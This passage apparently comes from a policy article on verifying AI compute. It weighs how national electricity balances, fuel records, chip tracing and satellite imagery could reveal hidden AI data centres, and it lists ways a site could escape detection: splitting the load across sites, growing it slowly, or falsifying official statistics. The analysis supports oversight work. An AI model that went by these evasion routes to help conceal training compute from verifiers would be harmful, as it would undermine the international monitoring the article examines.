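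Fuel records can also reveal a site that has its own generators and never appears in the electricity balance. How well this works depends on how much of that fuel the country already uses. A 100 MW site with gas turbines would use only 0.05% of the gas that American power stations burn. In Iceland, which has no gas pipelines and generates nearly all its electricity from hydropower and geothermal energy, a site of that size would need about 220 million litres of diesel a year if its generators were 40% efficient. The fuel would have to arrive by sea, and the exporting countries would also have records of it.

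### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving something like a million missing. A single site holding all of these would draw 1,000 to 1,300 MW. Even this implausibly large site would be below the American floor of 1,730 MW, and below China's at an s of 0.1%.

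Chips also keep getting more efficient. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that rate has held since the H100 came out in 2022, hardware from 2026 does about 6.6 times as much computing with the same power, and a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 20 MW instead of 130 MW. National statistics are not improving nearly as fast. The American floor would have been enough power for about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in 2022 and would be enough for nearly nine million now.

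Satellites are better than national balances at finding individual sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four smaller ones. This was one small study, and none of the owners was trying to hide anything, but 10 MW is less than a hundredth of the smallest data centre the American balance could reveal.

Splitting a load across many sites makes it harder to find in satellite images but doesn't make it smaller in a national balance. If a government linked 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each for one training run, each site might be too small for a satellite to identify, but together they would appear in the national balance as 130 MW of missing load, even if nobody knew where they were. That would be at the floor for the Irish consumption test and well above the likely floor in Iceland, but far too small to notice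 in the United States, China or India.

### Loads that leave no trace

However low its detection limit, a national balance will miss a site whose supplier reports its consumption correctly, a site whose generation and consumption are both missing from the statistics, and any load that a government has removed from figures it controls.

A load that grows slowly is also hard to find, even when the figures are reported honestly. If unrecorded sites in the United States added 100 MW a year, each year's increase would be only a sixth of the standard deviation. After ten years the hidden load would be 1,000 MW, but the analyst would be subtracting it as part of the normal trend.

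The formula cannot find a site that was already running in the first year of the series, because it measures only changes. To find such a site, the analyst needs an independent estimate of the total load at one moment, like the one Charles Reeves made for the CIA in 1959.
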